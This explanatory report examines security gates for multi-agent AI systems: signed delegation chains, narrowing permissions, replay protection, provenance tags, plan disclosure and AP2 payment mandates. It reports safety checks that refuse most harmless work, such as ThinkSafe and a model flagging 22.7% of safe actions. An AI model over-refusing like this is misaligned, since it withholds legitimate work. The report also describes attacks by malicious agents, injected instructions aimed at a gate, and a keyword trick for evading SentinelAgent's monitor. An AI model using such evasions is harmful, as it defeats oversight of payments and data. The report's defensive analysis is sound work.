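### What the auditor's 98% measures

Laws and colleagues also built an auditor that examines a trace after the task ends. It first repeats the cryptographic checks. A language model then reads a summary of each step and names the suspected malicious agent. Each summary gives the task the agent received, the work it kept, the work it passed on and its result.

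Researchers tested the auditor on HiddenBench, a set of problems in which each agent holds only part of the information needed. Teams of four agents attempted 20 tasks, five times each, with one randomly chosen agent carrying out one of 13 types of attack. Some attacks produced false answers, some wasted time and computing power, and others extracted private information from the other agents.

The auditor reportedly detected and correctly attributed 98% of attacks. The cryptographic checks caught four of the 13 attack types while the agents were still working, but they could only narrow the blame to two neighbouring agents, since either the sender or the recipient might be lying about a broken link. The language model handled the other nine types and identified the right agent 97% of the time on average. Its lowest rate was 83%, for attacks in which an agent passed on a corrupted intermediate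 result.

"Detected" overstates the result, at least for those nine types. The model was told that exactly one agent was an adversary and that it must name one even if none looked obviously malicious. With four agents in a team, a random guess would be right at least a quarter of the time. The model did far better than that, but the experiment does not show how often it would flag an honest agent when nothing was wrong, which someone running a gate would need to know.

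The result also depends on the auditor's prompt. On seven of the attack types, a prompt adapted from earlier work on finding failures averaged 64%, compared with 96% for the researchers' own prompt. In every test the attacker was an agent working against the user, so the 98% doesn't measure how well the auditor would recognise a user's own harmful plan spread over honest agents. The auditor also runs too late to stop a payment.

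### When someone steals a key

A chain of valid signatures can still be false if one of the signers has lost control of a key. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, consider tasks that pass between agents run by different companies. After an incident, an investigator would want to know which company's system released an output and whether the company before it had delegated the task.

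To show where a request came from, the ordinary software that hosts an agent signs a hash of the agent's exact output. The agent never holds the key, so a manipulated agent can't sign in its company's name. The signature doesn't show that the output is safe, because the hosting software signs harmful outputs too.

In a simple signed chain, the agent that receives a task signs a record naming the agent that delegated it, so anyone who steals the receiving agent's key can falsely name any delegator whose record is visible. Liu and Yu prevent this by requiring both companies to sign each handover. In the supplier case, someone who stole the invoice agent's key could not use it to claim that the finance director's agent had ordered the payment.

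They compared the methods in a small working system on a single computer, with a language model, a tool and separate processes standing in for the companies. All 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification. When they tried a false claim using only the recipient's key, the simple chain accepted it and the double-signed one rejected it. Tasks with double signatures took an average of 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 with no evidence. Those with the simple chain took 826 despite involving less work, so the small differences are probably partly due to ordinary variation in the model's speed.

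The delegator has to be online to sign, and if it refuses or doesn't answer, the handover fails. A thief with both companies' keys can still forge a handover. Liu and Yu tried 27,000 altered records on their three designs, and the software rejected every one. As they acknowledge, this only confirms that the software enforces its own rules against the attacks they thought of.

### Authority that only narrows

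If the manager may spend up to $10,000, the assistant may give the finance agent permission to spend $5,000 but not $15,000. In general, the permissions at each step must lie within the permissions at the step before:

permissions at step *i* + 1 ⊆ permissions at step *i*

Security engineers use the term "attenuation" for reducing the authority passed on at each step of a delegation chain. A chain can be complete and correctly signed without it. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), OAuth's token exchange can record who acted for whom but does not itself compute and enforce a reduction at each step.

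Donno and colleagues found the same gap in their own system. They tried 15 kinds of interference, such as impersonating a sender, changing the beneficiary or redirecting the request, and the system rejected 14. In the one it accepted, they expanded the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent to include approving reimbursements. The program checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but never compared their permissions. They tested this component in isolation. In the complete system, an outsider would have needed the shared key to make the same change.

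*AgentCap* (2026) describes a stricter procedure based on capabilities, the tokens that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem. Whoever delegates a task signs a token with narrower permissions than their own, and the system treats any attempt to widen them as malformed. The verifier works back from the latest token to the first, and at each step it checks the signature, compares the permissions with the delegator's at the time, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token. It never relies on an earlier check of the chain, so if a manager withdraws permission at noon, a payment attempted at one o'clock is blocked.

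A verifier comparing two permissions must be able to tell which is narrower. This is easy for amounts and dates, but it's less clear whether permission to "buy equipment for the new office" includes a coffee machine. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that narrowing requires an ordering of permissions by meaning, and that such orderings are still specific to each field. A payment gate should probably require limits that a simple program can compare, such as the amount, recipient and expiry date, and treat descriptions of purpose as information that still needs judgement.

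Narrowing each permission also doesn't limit their total. Suppose the manager with $10,000 to spend gives three agents permission to spend $4,900 each. Each permission is narrower than the manager's, so all three chains pass, yet the agents can spend $14,700 between them. *Bounded Agents* finds that the established methods lack, among other things, permissions that depend on what the agent has already done. For payments, the obvious remedy is for the gate to deduct each one from a shared budget.

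### One authorisation, one payment

A genuine chain is no use if someone can attach it to another request, so each agent in the reimbursement system signs an envelope. The envelope names the sender and recipient and contains hashes of the request's text and the attached authorisation. The authorisation evidence contains its own hash of the agreed terms, such as the amount, beneficiary and treatment. If an agent without the shared key changes the beneficiary, the terms no longer match the hash.

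A thief could also resend an entire genuine request to get a second payment. The usual defence is a nonce, a number that the recipient accepts only once. Donno and colleagues use one nonce for the request and another for the authorisation, because an agent can write and sign a new request that reuses an old authorisation. The new request has a fresh nonce and a valid signature, so the recipient can detect the reuse only by checking the authorisation's nonce.

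Their prototype rejected all 100 attempts at each of the two kinds of replay. But each agent kept its list of used nonces in its own memory and lost it on restarting, and they did not test duplicates that arrive at the same moment. If a company runs two copies of its payment agent with separate lists, each copy could honour the same authorisation once. A payment agent needs a single lasting record of used authorisations that all its copies check before releasing money.

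The trace designed by Laws and colleagues is weaker on this point. An honest agent refuses a message if it has already accepted the same step of the same task. But a malicious agent can send one task along two paths. If one path is longer, the same payment could reach the gate once as step 4 and once as step 5 (an inference from the rule). Laws and colleagues guarantee only that an auditor with both versions can prove who split the task. That proof may not recover the money, so a payment gate should mark the authorisation itself as used, whichever path it took.

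### Files with no known origin

Even when the delegation chain is perfect, a request may depend on a file whose origin nobody can trace. For example, one agent might write a supplier's bank details into a shared record, and weeks later another might copy them into a payment request without knowing who wrote them or why. *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* calls this a provenance gap. Attackers can exploit it by leaving a harmless-looking file that contributes to harm only when a later agent uses it. The proposed remedy is a lineage tag, a verifiable label that stays with a file and records its origin and later changes.

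*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends storing each item with its source type, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed the source, its confidence, and its update history. Without this information, a later check can examine only the content. The update history may matter most for a supplier record. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) distinguishes a stored item's lineage, which includes what it replaced and what now depends on it, from the text that led to a result and the computation that produced it. A payment agent with access to the lineage could see that the supplier's account number replaced a different one two days ago.

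Language models do not reliably preserve provenance tags. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, the cheaper model left the provenance warning out of many of its reports. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents' long-term memory, where a summary may combine many sourced items into one with no source. In the design in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), trusted code rather than the model writes the source labels, using the records that an operation actually used. The model may change the content but not the labels, and the system withholds or quarantines any output with missing or extra labels.

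*MemLineage* (2026) connects the tags to a gate. The system signs every item in an agent's memory, records it in a log that allows additions but not deletions, and links it to the items it was derived from. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, the system checks the items behind the proposal and blocks the action if any of them derives too strongly from an external source.

This rule would be awkward for a payment gate because invoices come from outside the company. Refusing every payment based on external information would block almost all payments, and exempting invoices would exempt forged ones too. A more workable rule, though no source here tests it, is to accept the amount from an invoice but require the account number to come from a record that someone in the company confirmed separately.

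### The three payments with complete chains

Suppose the three requests for $4,900 arrive with complete chains and tagged files. If one person is behind all of them, the chains begin with that person's signature, even though different agents made the requests. The supplier record may show that the same person had the record created the day before. If three departments ordered independently, each chain begins with a different principal's signature. The payment agent can then distinguish these two cases, which looked identical when it saw only the requests.

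The payment agent should stop the third payment in both situations because it exceeds the weekly cap. The chains affect what happens next. Three departments only need to coordinate their orders, but one person who kept each payment just under the limit should have to explain why. The payment agent can tell these situations apart only if it keeps the earlier chains and compares them. If the person persuades two colleagues to submit one request each, the chains will no longer share a signature.

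Checking where a request came from does not reveal a fraudulent purpose. Suppose an employee with authority to approve invoices submits a forged one for $4,900. The employee's signature is genuine, the permissions narrow correctly along the chain of authorisation, the authorisation is new, and the invoice is correctly tagged as having arrived by email. All of this would also be true of an honest supplier's invoice. A complete chain is about as common in this kind of fraud as in honest work, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

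### Missing chains, false chains and true ones

Chains can fail a gate in three ways, and better cryptography helps with only one of them.

The chain behind a request will often be missing for some time, at least between companies. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) reports a scan of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 public agent cards, the files in which Agent2Agent agents describe themselves. The scan would not detect agents inside companies, but it suggests that few organisations yet publish even a description of an agent, let alone offer a verifiable chain behind its requests.

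A missing chain is more suspicious when more honest requesters supply one. If 95% of legitimate requests and all harmful ones lack a chain, its absence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, and a gate that refused every request without one would have a false denial rate of 95%. If a company requires chains from its own agents, so that only 1% of legitimate requests lack one compared with half of the harmful ones, the ratio is 50. (These percentages are illustrative.) It therefore makes sense to require chains inside the company first, and to give outside requests without one a lower spending limit.

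The chain may be false because someone used a shared key to alter the terms, stole a signing key or attached a genuine authorisation to the wrong request. Stronger cryptography helps against these attacks. The gate should refuse such a request and report it, since honest agents rarely produce a broken signature except through software faults. The company can then revoke the key, although it may not be able to tell from a broken link which of two agents was responsible.

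The chain may also be accurate, and every agent may have signed in good faith without knowing the plan. In a similar case in May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, which makes programming tools, through TanStack's own release system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company StepSecurity found that the packages had valid provenance records, which correctly identified the system that built them. The records couldn't show that attackers were misusing that system. Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) reports that packages republished from other companies also had provenance that appeared valid, but the malware had forged it.

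A release gate that trusted any package with a valid record from the right system would have let the TanStack packages through. It could have caught them by inspecting the code, because the harm was in the package. In the supplier case, the payment agent can't find the harm by inspecting the request. The records agent truthfully signs that it created a supplier on request, and the invoice agent truthfully signs that the invoice matches the record. Both agents are lax and never checked whether the supplier was real, so their signatures prove only that they did what they were told. To judge the purpose of a request, the payment agent would have to know the plan and check each request against it.

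## Requiring the plan behind a request

Plan disclosure means giving the gate the goal behind a request and the other steps in the plan. A company can make this a condition of approval for its own agents, much as a finance department may require a purchase order before it pays an invoice. An agent that makes a deceptive request can also submit a false plan, so how much disclosure helps depends on what a plan has to state and how much of it the gate can check.

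### What a plan states and what the gate checks

A useful plan has six parts. The list is a synthesis, since each of the systems described below uses only some of them.

| Part of the plan | Example for a payment | What the gate can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Buy desks for the new office by 30 June | Judge whether each step has a place in the work |
| Principal | The head of facilities | Find out who answers for the plan and what they may spend |
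| Steps | Create the supplier record, order, confirm delivery, pay | Recognise a request that no step covers |
| Executor of each step | The warehouse agent confirms delivery, the finance agent requests payment | Refuse a payment request from any other agent |
| Expected effects | One payment of $4,900, and no other payment to this supplier this week | Add the effects to those of other plans and compare the total with the limits |
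| Conditions for stopping | No delivery, a changed account number or a second invoice | Stop approving requests when one of these occurs |

With this information, the gate can make four checks:

1. The request belongs to the plan.
2. The plan serves the stated goal.
3. The combined effects are allowed.
4. Later conduct matches the plan.

A simple program can check whether a request belongs to the plan by comparing its agent, action, amount and recipient with a listed step and confirming that the earlier steps are complete. Judging whether the steps serve the goal usually requires a language model or a person.

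To check the combined effects, the gate has to work out what state each step would leave the system in, and every one of those states has to be acceptable. A plan that opens a customer database to the internet for an hour and then closes it is dangerous even though it ends safely. The check on the agent's conduct comes after approval, so it may be too late to recover a payment, but it can stop the next one.

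The employee with the forged invoice could pass every test of the delegation chain. If the gate also required a plan, the employee would have to say who confirmed the delivery, and the gate could check this with the warehouse agent. To commit the fraud, the employee would then need a false delivery record or an accomplice.

### SentinelAgent's scope rule

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for US federal agencies that checks whether an agent's actions fall within its assigned work and whether that work serves the original goal. Whenever one agent hands work to another, a central service issues a signed token with the new agent's permissions and a description of the subtask. The service is ordinary software that doesn't rely on a large language model.

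Permissions can only narrow from one agent to the next. SentinelAgent then translates each permission into a list of specific calls to other software, called a manifest, and blocks everything else:

calls the agent makes ⊆ calls in its manifest

In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits. An intake agent may read records and query eligibility, but gives a second agent only the permission to read records. When the second agent tries to send data to an outside address, the system blocks the call because it isn't in the manifest. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile from the result. A separate check on outputs blocks the profile because the agent may return only record data, summaries and counts.

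Patil acknowledges that the manifest can't catch misuse of a permitted call, since the same query can serve an eligibility decision or unlawful profiling. The output check helps only if the system can identify the type of each output. In the simulation, each output carried a tag naming its type, so a demographic profile that an agent tagged as a summary would presumably have passed the check.

### Comparing a subtask with the original goal

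SentinelAgent compares every subtask with the goal at the start of the chain, rather than with the previous subtask. This is sensible because a series of small departures can end far from what the user asked for, even if each subtask fits the one before it.

The comparison has three layers. A keyword filter first rejects descriptions with words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal. It receives one statement that the agent is authorised to pursue the goal and performs only tasks that support it, and another describing what the agent is doing now. False alarms fell from 18% to 2% when these statements replaced the bare goal and subtask.

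The last layer can override the model. If the model finds a contradiction but the description contains a word typical of office work, such as "verify", "calculate" or "generate", and no forbidden word, the system changes the verdict to neutral and lets the subtask through. Patil added this because the model tends to mistake a change of topic for a contradiction. In effect, the rule is:

reject if there is a forbidden word, or if there is a contradiction and no office word

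The agent requesting approval may also write the description. If so, it can add "verify" to a harmful subtask, avoid the forbidden words, and switch off the only layer that checks meaning. This is an inference from the rule, not an attack that Patil reports. A gate would do better to ask the principal about a contradiction, and to clear it automatically only on evidence that the requester can't write, such as a matching step in a plan the principal signed.

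Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught | Legitimate scenarios blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the goal, standard model | 20 of 150 | 0 of 366 |
| Permitted calls | 130 of 150 | 0 of 366 |
| Permitted outputs | 20 of 150 | 0 of 366 |
| Permitted calls and outputs | 150 of 150 | 0 of 366 |
| All three | 150 of 150 | 0 of 366 |

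The comparison with the goal added no detections. Patil says it is useful because it stops some attacks earlier, before the agent receives a token. In a separate test with carefully reworded attacks, the comparison alone caught 3 of 23.

Further training on 190 examples raised the model's detection rate from 1.7% to 88.3%. Patil lists this figure beside a false alarm rate of zero, but the detection rate seems to be for the model alone and the false alarm rate for the model with the override. The trained model objected to 12.3% of harmless subtasks, and the override removed those objections. The override can also cancel correct objections, so the detection rate with the override may be lower than 88.3%.

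The perfect overall score also deserves caution because Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and built the attacks so that at least one check could catch them. Patil says a benchmark from outsiders would be stronger evidence.

The most informative test for a gate may be a set of eight descriptions that fit both a legitimate and a harmful purpose. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or the sale of data to insurers. The keyword filter flagged none of the eight, and the trained model classified six as neutral. As with other look-alike requests, the gate would need facts from elsewhere, such as who the partners are and what they will receive, so a plan should state its expected effects.

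### Software release and the signed layout

Software developers already have a way to commit to a sequence of steps in advance. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that protects software on its way from the programmer to the user. The project's owner signs a file called a layout before the work starts. The layout defines the steps, who may carry out each one, and how the files from one step feed into the next, according to the *in-toto security self-assessment* from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects.

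Whoever carries out a step signs a record of its input and output files, and a verifier compares these records with the layout. In in-toto's *Layout Creation Example*, one person updates a version number and another packages the software. The final inspection unpacks the archive and requires the source file inside to match the one from the update. If someone swaps the file between the two steps, the inspection fails.

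Each list of rules in an in-toto layout implicitly ends by allowing everything it doesn't mention. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes the specification's advice to end every list with a rule that disallows the rest. A plan that a gate checks requests against needs the same final rule, or an agent can make a request that no step covers.

The other limit is that someone has to know the steps beforehand. Liu and Yu contrast in-toto's fixed layout with agents that delegate work as the need arises. A weekly software release can use the same layout each time, but an agent with a new task would need a new signed plan and might have to revise it soon after.

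### Three harmless changes that are unsafe together

Suppose a company's reporting service calculates sales totals and saves them in a folder that only the data team can open. The service's account can read only the totals. Three agents each ask the release gate to approve one change.

| Change | Ordinary reason | Why it is harmless alone |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: the account may read customer records | Analysts want totals by region | Nothing copies the records anywhere |
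| Configuration: anyone on the internet can open the folder | The company wants to publish its totals | The folder contains only totals |
| Scheduled job: every night, copy everything the account can read into the folder | The data team wants a backup | The account can read only totals, and the folder is private |

Any two of these changes are also safe together, provided the data team is allowed to see customer records. Of the eight ways to accept or reject the three changes, only accepting all three exposes the records, because the company then publishes them every night.

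A layout wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each change could come from the right agent, after a proper review, with every file matching. The *in toto spec* states that in-toto doesn't record file permissions or enforce any particular set of rules, so an owner could even write a layout with no code review. Following the layout proves that each change followed the prescribed process, but not that the changes are safe together.

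If the plan lists all three changes, the gate can apply them to a copy of the system's settings and test whether an outsider could reach customer records. If the changes arrive under three unrelated plans, the gate can still stop the last one by checking the live settings. When the request for the scheduled job arrives, the account can already read customer records and the folder is already public. This works in any order, because whichever change comes last would complete the exposure. The gate also has to count changes it has approved but nobody has installed yet, or two could go through at the same moment.

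### When the machine's state can replace the plan

Operators of physical equipment have long relied on the present state in this way. An interlock is a control that permits a command only if the machine is in a suitable state. A press with an interlock, for example, won't close while its guard is open. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) expresses the principle for robots:

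action *i* ∈ safe actions in the state after action *i* − 1

An interlock can defeat decomposition completely. Suppose the machine starts in a safe state and the interlock permits only commands that lead to another safe state. The machine then stays safe after any number of commands, whoever sent them and for whatever reason. If opening two valves together is dangerous, the interlock blocks the command to open the second while the first is open. This requires no information about whether the two requests came from different agents with a common plan.

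Checking the system's state can replace knowing the plan only if the danger shows up in something the gate can measure. A power switch's position doesn't show whether someone turned it off for a repair or a burglary. The measurement must also be current and complete. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) warns that a correct laboratory workflow can become unsafe if the software ignores cooling times or calibration. Some machines that seal sample plates stay hot after use, so a reading of "off" doesn't mean the machine is safe to touch.

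Some dangers develop without a command. An interlock that only approves or refuses requests can't turn off a forgotten stove, so the machine also needs a timer. A moving robot can also reach a position that is safe for now but from which it can't stop in time. Engineers can calculate in advance the set of states from which the robot can continue safely. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes filters that reject any plan that would take the robot outside that set.

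### Plans and interlocks in automated laboratories

Several recent laboratory systems check both the plan and the state. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that prepares chemical solutions. Before each action, a gate checks that the command has the right form, fits the progress of the experiment, and is physically possible in the current state. For example, it blocks the robot arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube.

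*AutoLab* (2026), a platform for wireless network experiments, requires the complete timed sequence of commands and the devices' starting positions. The same program checks them when the researcher prepares the experiment and again when the laboratory's operator registers it, so a researcher can't avoid the rules by editing the file between the two checks. The design in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) simulates the experiment first and tests it against limits such as container volumes and incompatible chemicals. Checking combined effects this way is easier in a laboratory than in a company because someone can list most of the laboratory's dangerous combinations.

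These systems also prevent the AI agent from controlling the machinery directly. In *PUDA* (2026), agents choose named commands and fill in the values, but human-reviewed driver software moves the hardware. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) leaves the safety interlocks under the laboratory's control and checks each request against approved limits for the whole series of experiments.

Much of this work consists of designs with little safety testing. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a gate that would monitor timing rules throughout an experiment, including long waits, but says its safety still has to be tested on real hardware.

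### Tests of single actions and whole sequences

The best comparison of the two kinds of check comes from simulated household robots. *RoboSafe* (2025) distinguishes an action that is dangerous in the present situation, such as starting a microwave with a fork inside, from danger that arises over a sequence of actions, such as leaving a stove on. *RoboSafe* tested several safety systems with three robot agents based on GPT-4o.

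| Safety system | Dangerous single-situation tasks carried out | Long tasks planned safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 10% | 96% |
| ThinkSafe, which judges each action | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| RoboSafe, which also judges sequences | 5% | 37% | 89% |

ThinkSafe stopped most single dangerous actions, but it made long tasks slightly worse and blocked most harmless work. According to the researchers, it often refused harmless steps that the robot needed to finish a task.

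RoboSafe enforces three kinds of rule about sequences. One action may have to come before another, such as removing the fork before starting the microwave. An action may require another within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove. Or a second action may have to follow immediately. If the robot breaks a rule, the system inserts the missing action into its plan. RoboSafe works out the rules from the user's instruction, so it depends on a kind of plan disclosure. Even with RoboSafe, the robots failed to plan about 63% of the long tasks safely.

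*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with nine language models. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time. When it had to plan whole household tasks with about 12 hazards each, its best setup produced plans that were both safe and successful 78% of the time. No other model reached 65%. Writing a safe plan is harder than reviewing one, so the planning figures probably understate how well the models would do as gates.

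The same study shows that judging each action strictly leads to refusals of safe ones. Gemini wrongly classified 22.7% of safe actions as unsafe. If its errors were independent, a harmless 21-step plan would have less than a 1% chance of finishing without a refusal. Real plans would do better, because the safe actions in the test closely resembled dangerous ones, but errors still accumulate when a gate judges every step. This is a good reason to approve the whole plan once and then use simple rules to check that each request belongs to it.

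### Honest agents often depart from their plans

Checking an agent's conduct against its plan is hard because even honest agents often don't do what they said they would. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three language models to write a plan and then carry it out. On three sets of tasks, covering web browsing, software repair and simulated household work, the agents completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. For plans of more than ten steps, the figure was never above about 11%. On a fourth set of tasks, agents completed their plans in order in 42% to 68% of runs.

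These figures are rough because an automatic checker matched the steps to the actions, and it agreed only moderately with human reviewers, who agreed little better with each other. The researchers were studying competence, so the departures from the plan aren't evidence of dishonesty.

A departure from the plan is therefore weak evidence of harm. If 70% of honest runs and every harmful run depart from the plan, a departure is only about 1.4 times as likely in a harmful run as in an honest one, and refusing every departure would block most legitimate work. The gate should give less weight to the order of the steps than to whether the effects stay within the declared limits and whether a stopping condition has occurred.

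Companies can also make their agents more predictable. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved results. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so an agent shouldn't have to follow a bad plan just because the gate has approved it. Oota and colleagues used conventional software to take the agent through the structure of its plan, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its memory.

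### False, partial and vague plans

People with harmful purposes will lie about their plans, but a lie has to agree with more facts than a bare request does. A false plan for buying desks needs a supplier, a delivery and someone to confirm it, and the gate can compare these with records that the liar doesn't control. Disclosure doesn't help the gate tell a false plan from the true one when both have the same steps and visible effects, as with a bribe disguised as a consultant's fee. It does leave a signed statement that investigators can use later.

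A plan can also be accurate but incomplete. One person could split a harmful project into three honest-looking plans, just as they could split it into three requests. Refusing requests that no plan covers won't help, because a plan covers each one. The gate would have to add up the expected effects of different plans or look at the state they produce. When the plans reach different gates, the gates would need a cross-request monitor, a system that judges a request together with earlier ones.

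Vague plans are an easier problem to deal with. A goal such as "manage supplier relationships" could cover almost any payment. As with permissions, the gate can require limits that a program can compare, and give less authority to plans without them. Patil reports a similar problem with manifests that use wildcards to permit every query of a certain kind. More precise manifests need updating more often.

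### Plans that change

An agent that finds a supplier has no desks in stock should be able to choose another supplier. On the household tasks in the study by Oota and colleagues, all three models succeeded more often when they could revise the remaining steps than when they had to follow a fixed plan. On software repair, two of the three did worse when they could revise. A gate that forbids changes to the plan would sometimes make honest agents less useful.

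The gate should treat a revision as a new version of the plan and require new approval from the principal if the recipient, total or goal changes. The combined effects must include the steps already completed. Otherwise, an agent could spend $4,900, revise its plan and have its spending counted from zero again. The gate should also compare the new version with the original goal, for the same reason that SentinelAgent compares every subtask with the start of the chain. These rules for revisions remain an inference, because they have not been tested as a whole in any of the systems described here.

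### Instructions aimed at the gate

A longer description gives an attacker more room to influence a gate that uses a language model. The attacker might write in the goal that a director has already approved the payment and no further checks are necessary. If the model treats this as an instruction, requiring the plan has made the gate less safe.

Patil argues that SentinelAgent's central service is immune to such attacks because it never treats language as instructions. This is an advantage, but the override shows that one harmless-looking word can change a decision without giving an order.

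A careful design would have a conventional program check the recipient, amount, executor and limits, and let a language model read only the free text. The model could raise an objection or request human review, but its output could not increase the amount or remove a check. An attacker might still manipulate the model into raising no objection, but the fixed rules would still apply. This arrangement is an inference from the designs above, and it works less well where the decision depends mostly on the request's purpose.

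### Legitimate secrets

A company planning to buy a competitor may pay a firm to value that competitor. If the payment agent belongs to a bank or a shared service, the company has a good reason not to name the competitor. Plans can also include medical details, prices from other suppliers or personal information about someone who never agreed to share it. Patil notes that SentinelAgent doesn't yet model consent, and suggests that each token record which data a citizen has released and for what purpose.

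The gate often needs less than the full plan. For the valuation, it might need only the recipient, the amount, the spending limit and the signature of a director authorized to approve the work. Payment systems can reveal some fields and withhold others, as the next section describes.

If the hidden part matters to the decision, the company could show the whole plan to a reviewer both sides trust. The reviewer would sign a statement that the plan's combined effects comply with the gate's rules, without revealing the plan. The gate would then be only as reliable as the reviewer.

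A cheaper option is for the company to give the gate a hash of the full plan, calculated with a random number so that nobody can identify the plan by guessing. If a dispute arises, the company reveals the plan and the number, and anyone can confirm that the plan hasn't changed. The gate still can't judge the hidden steps before it approves the payment, so this helps an investigation more than it prevents harm. (Both options are applications of established methods, not results from tests of AI gates.)

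The gate must also limit what its refusals reveal. When LabEvolver's gate refuses an action, it tells the planning agent which rule the action broke. With lessons stored from earlier runs, refusals while adjusting a solution's acidity fell by 60%. Detailed explanations are useful within one laboratory, but between companies they could reveal another customer's plan or show someone with a harmful plan exactly what to change. The gate could give outsiders a general reason and keep the full explanation for whoever is responsible for its decisions.

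## Carrying the buyer's intent to a payment gate

Banks already have to send some context with a transfer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its Recommendation 16 in 2025. The recommendation calls for information on the payer and the payee to accompany a bank transfer. This information helps a bank find out who is paying whom, but not what the money is for.

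When an AI agent does the shopping, a payment gate also needs evidence of what the buyer authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through mandates, signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) dates AP2 version 0.2 to April 2026, and it was still the documented version in late August. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the specification will continue within the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

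Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related scheme, also keeps a signed record of the user's instructions. Any such record depends on the agent understanding the instructions correctly, so the main weakness of AP2, described below, probably applies to both.

### Roles and mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
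- The merchant supplies the goods and signs the final basket.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for approved purchases.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what the agent proposes and records the user's consent.

One company can fill several of these roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every party has to run its checks in conventional code. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop malicious text from manipulating an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

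The credential provider is the closest thing to a gate, because it must check a mandate before it issues the payment token. A gate built on a language model could add a judgement at this point, but it couldn't replace the fixed checks.

A mandate is open if it sets limits for a future purchase and closed if it covers one specific transaction. AP2 has an open and a closed mandate for the purchase and another pair for the payment, four in all.

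| Mandate | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The merchant |
| Closed checkout | The exact basket | The merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on amounts, payees, payment methods and dates | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed payment | One payee, amount and payment method | The same parties as the open payment mandate |

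### Buying with the user present

If the user is there to approve the purchase, only the closed mandates are necessary. A purchase has six steps:

1. The shopping agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent chooses one of the payment methods that the credential provider offers.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the basket and the payment. Once the user approves, for example with a fingerprint, it signs both closed mandates.
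4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks them against the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

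AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign a mandate with its own key, instead of the user's, after the user consents. The merchant and the credential provider then have to trust that the company asked the user, and the company has to keep its key where the agent can't use it.

### Buying while the user is away

A user might instead ask an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100, and leave before that happens. The agent first repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user approves this on the trusted surface, which signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

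When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the two closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. Whoever receives them checks that the purchase stays within the user's limits. In an example from AP2, the user permits one pair of limited-edition trainers from a named merchant for up to $200, and the agent buys them for $199. The open mandates expire after an hour.

If a merchant or the credential provider can't tell whether a basket meets the user's limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly. If a mandate contains a type of limit that the recipient's software doesn't recognise, the check must fail.

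This last rule could help a gate that wants more context, because anyone may define a new type of limit. A company could, for example, require each payment to match a step in a signed plan and put the plan's hash in the mandate. Merchants and providers whose software didn't support the new limit would then have to refuse the purchase or ask the user. (This use is an inference, and AP2 doesn't define such a limit.)

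### The hash that connects the payment to the basket

A hash of the merchant's signed basket links the payment to the purchase. The closed checkout mandate contains this hash as `checkout_hash`, and the closed payment mandate contains the same value as `transaction_id`. If someone attaches the payment mandate for the $199 trainers to a different basket, the hashes no longer match.

Open mandates need another connection because the basket doesn't exist yet when the user signs them. The open payment mandate therefore contains a hash of the open checkout mandate. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so an agent can't sign a purchase under strict limits and then present it with looser ones.

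| Who checks | What they check | What they normally don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The basket matches the one it signed and fits the user's limits on items and merchants | The user's purchases elsewhere |
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | The payee, amount, payment method and date fit the user's limits | The items in the basket |
| Payment processor | The payment token belongs to this basket | The user's purchases through other processors |

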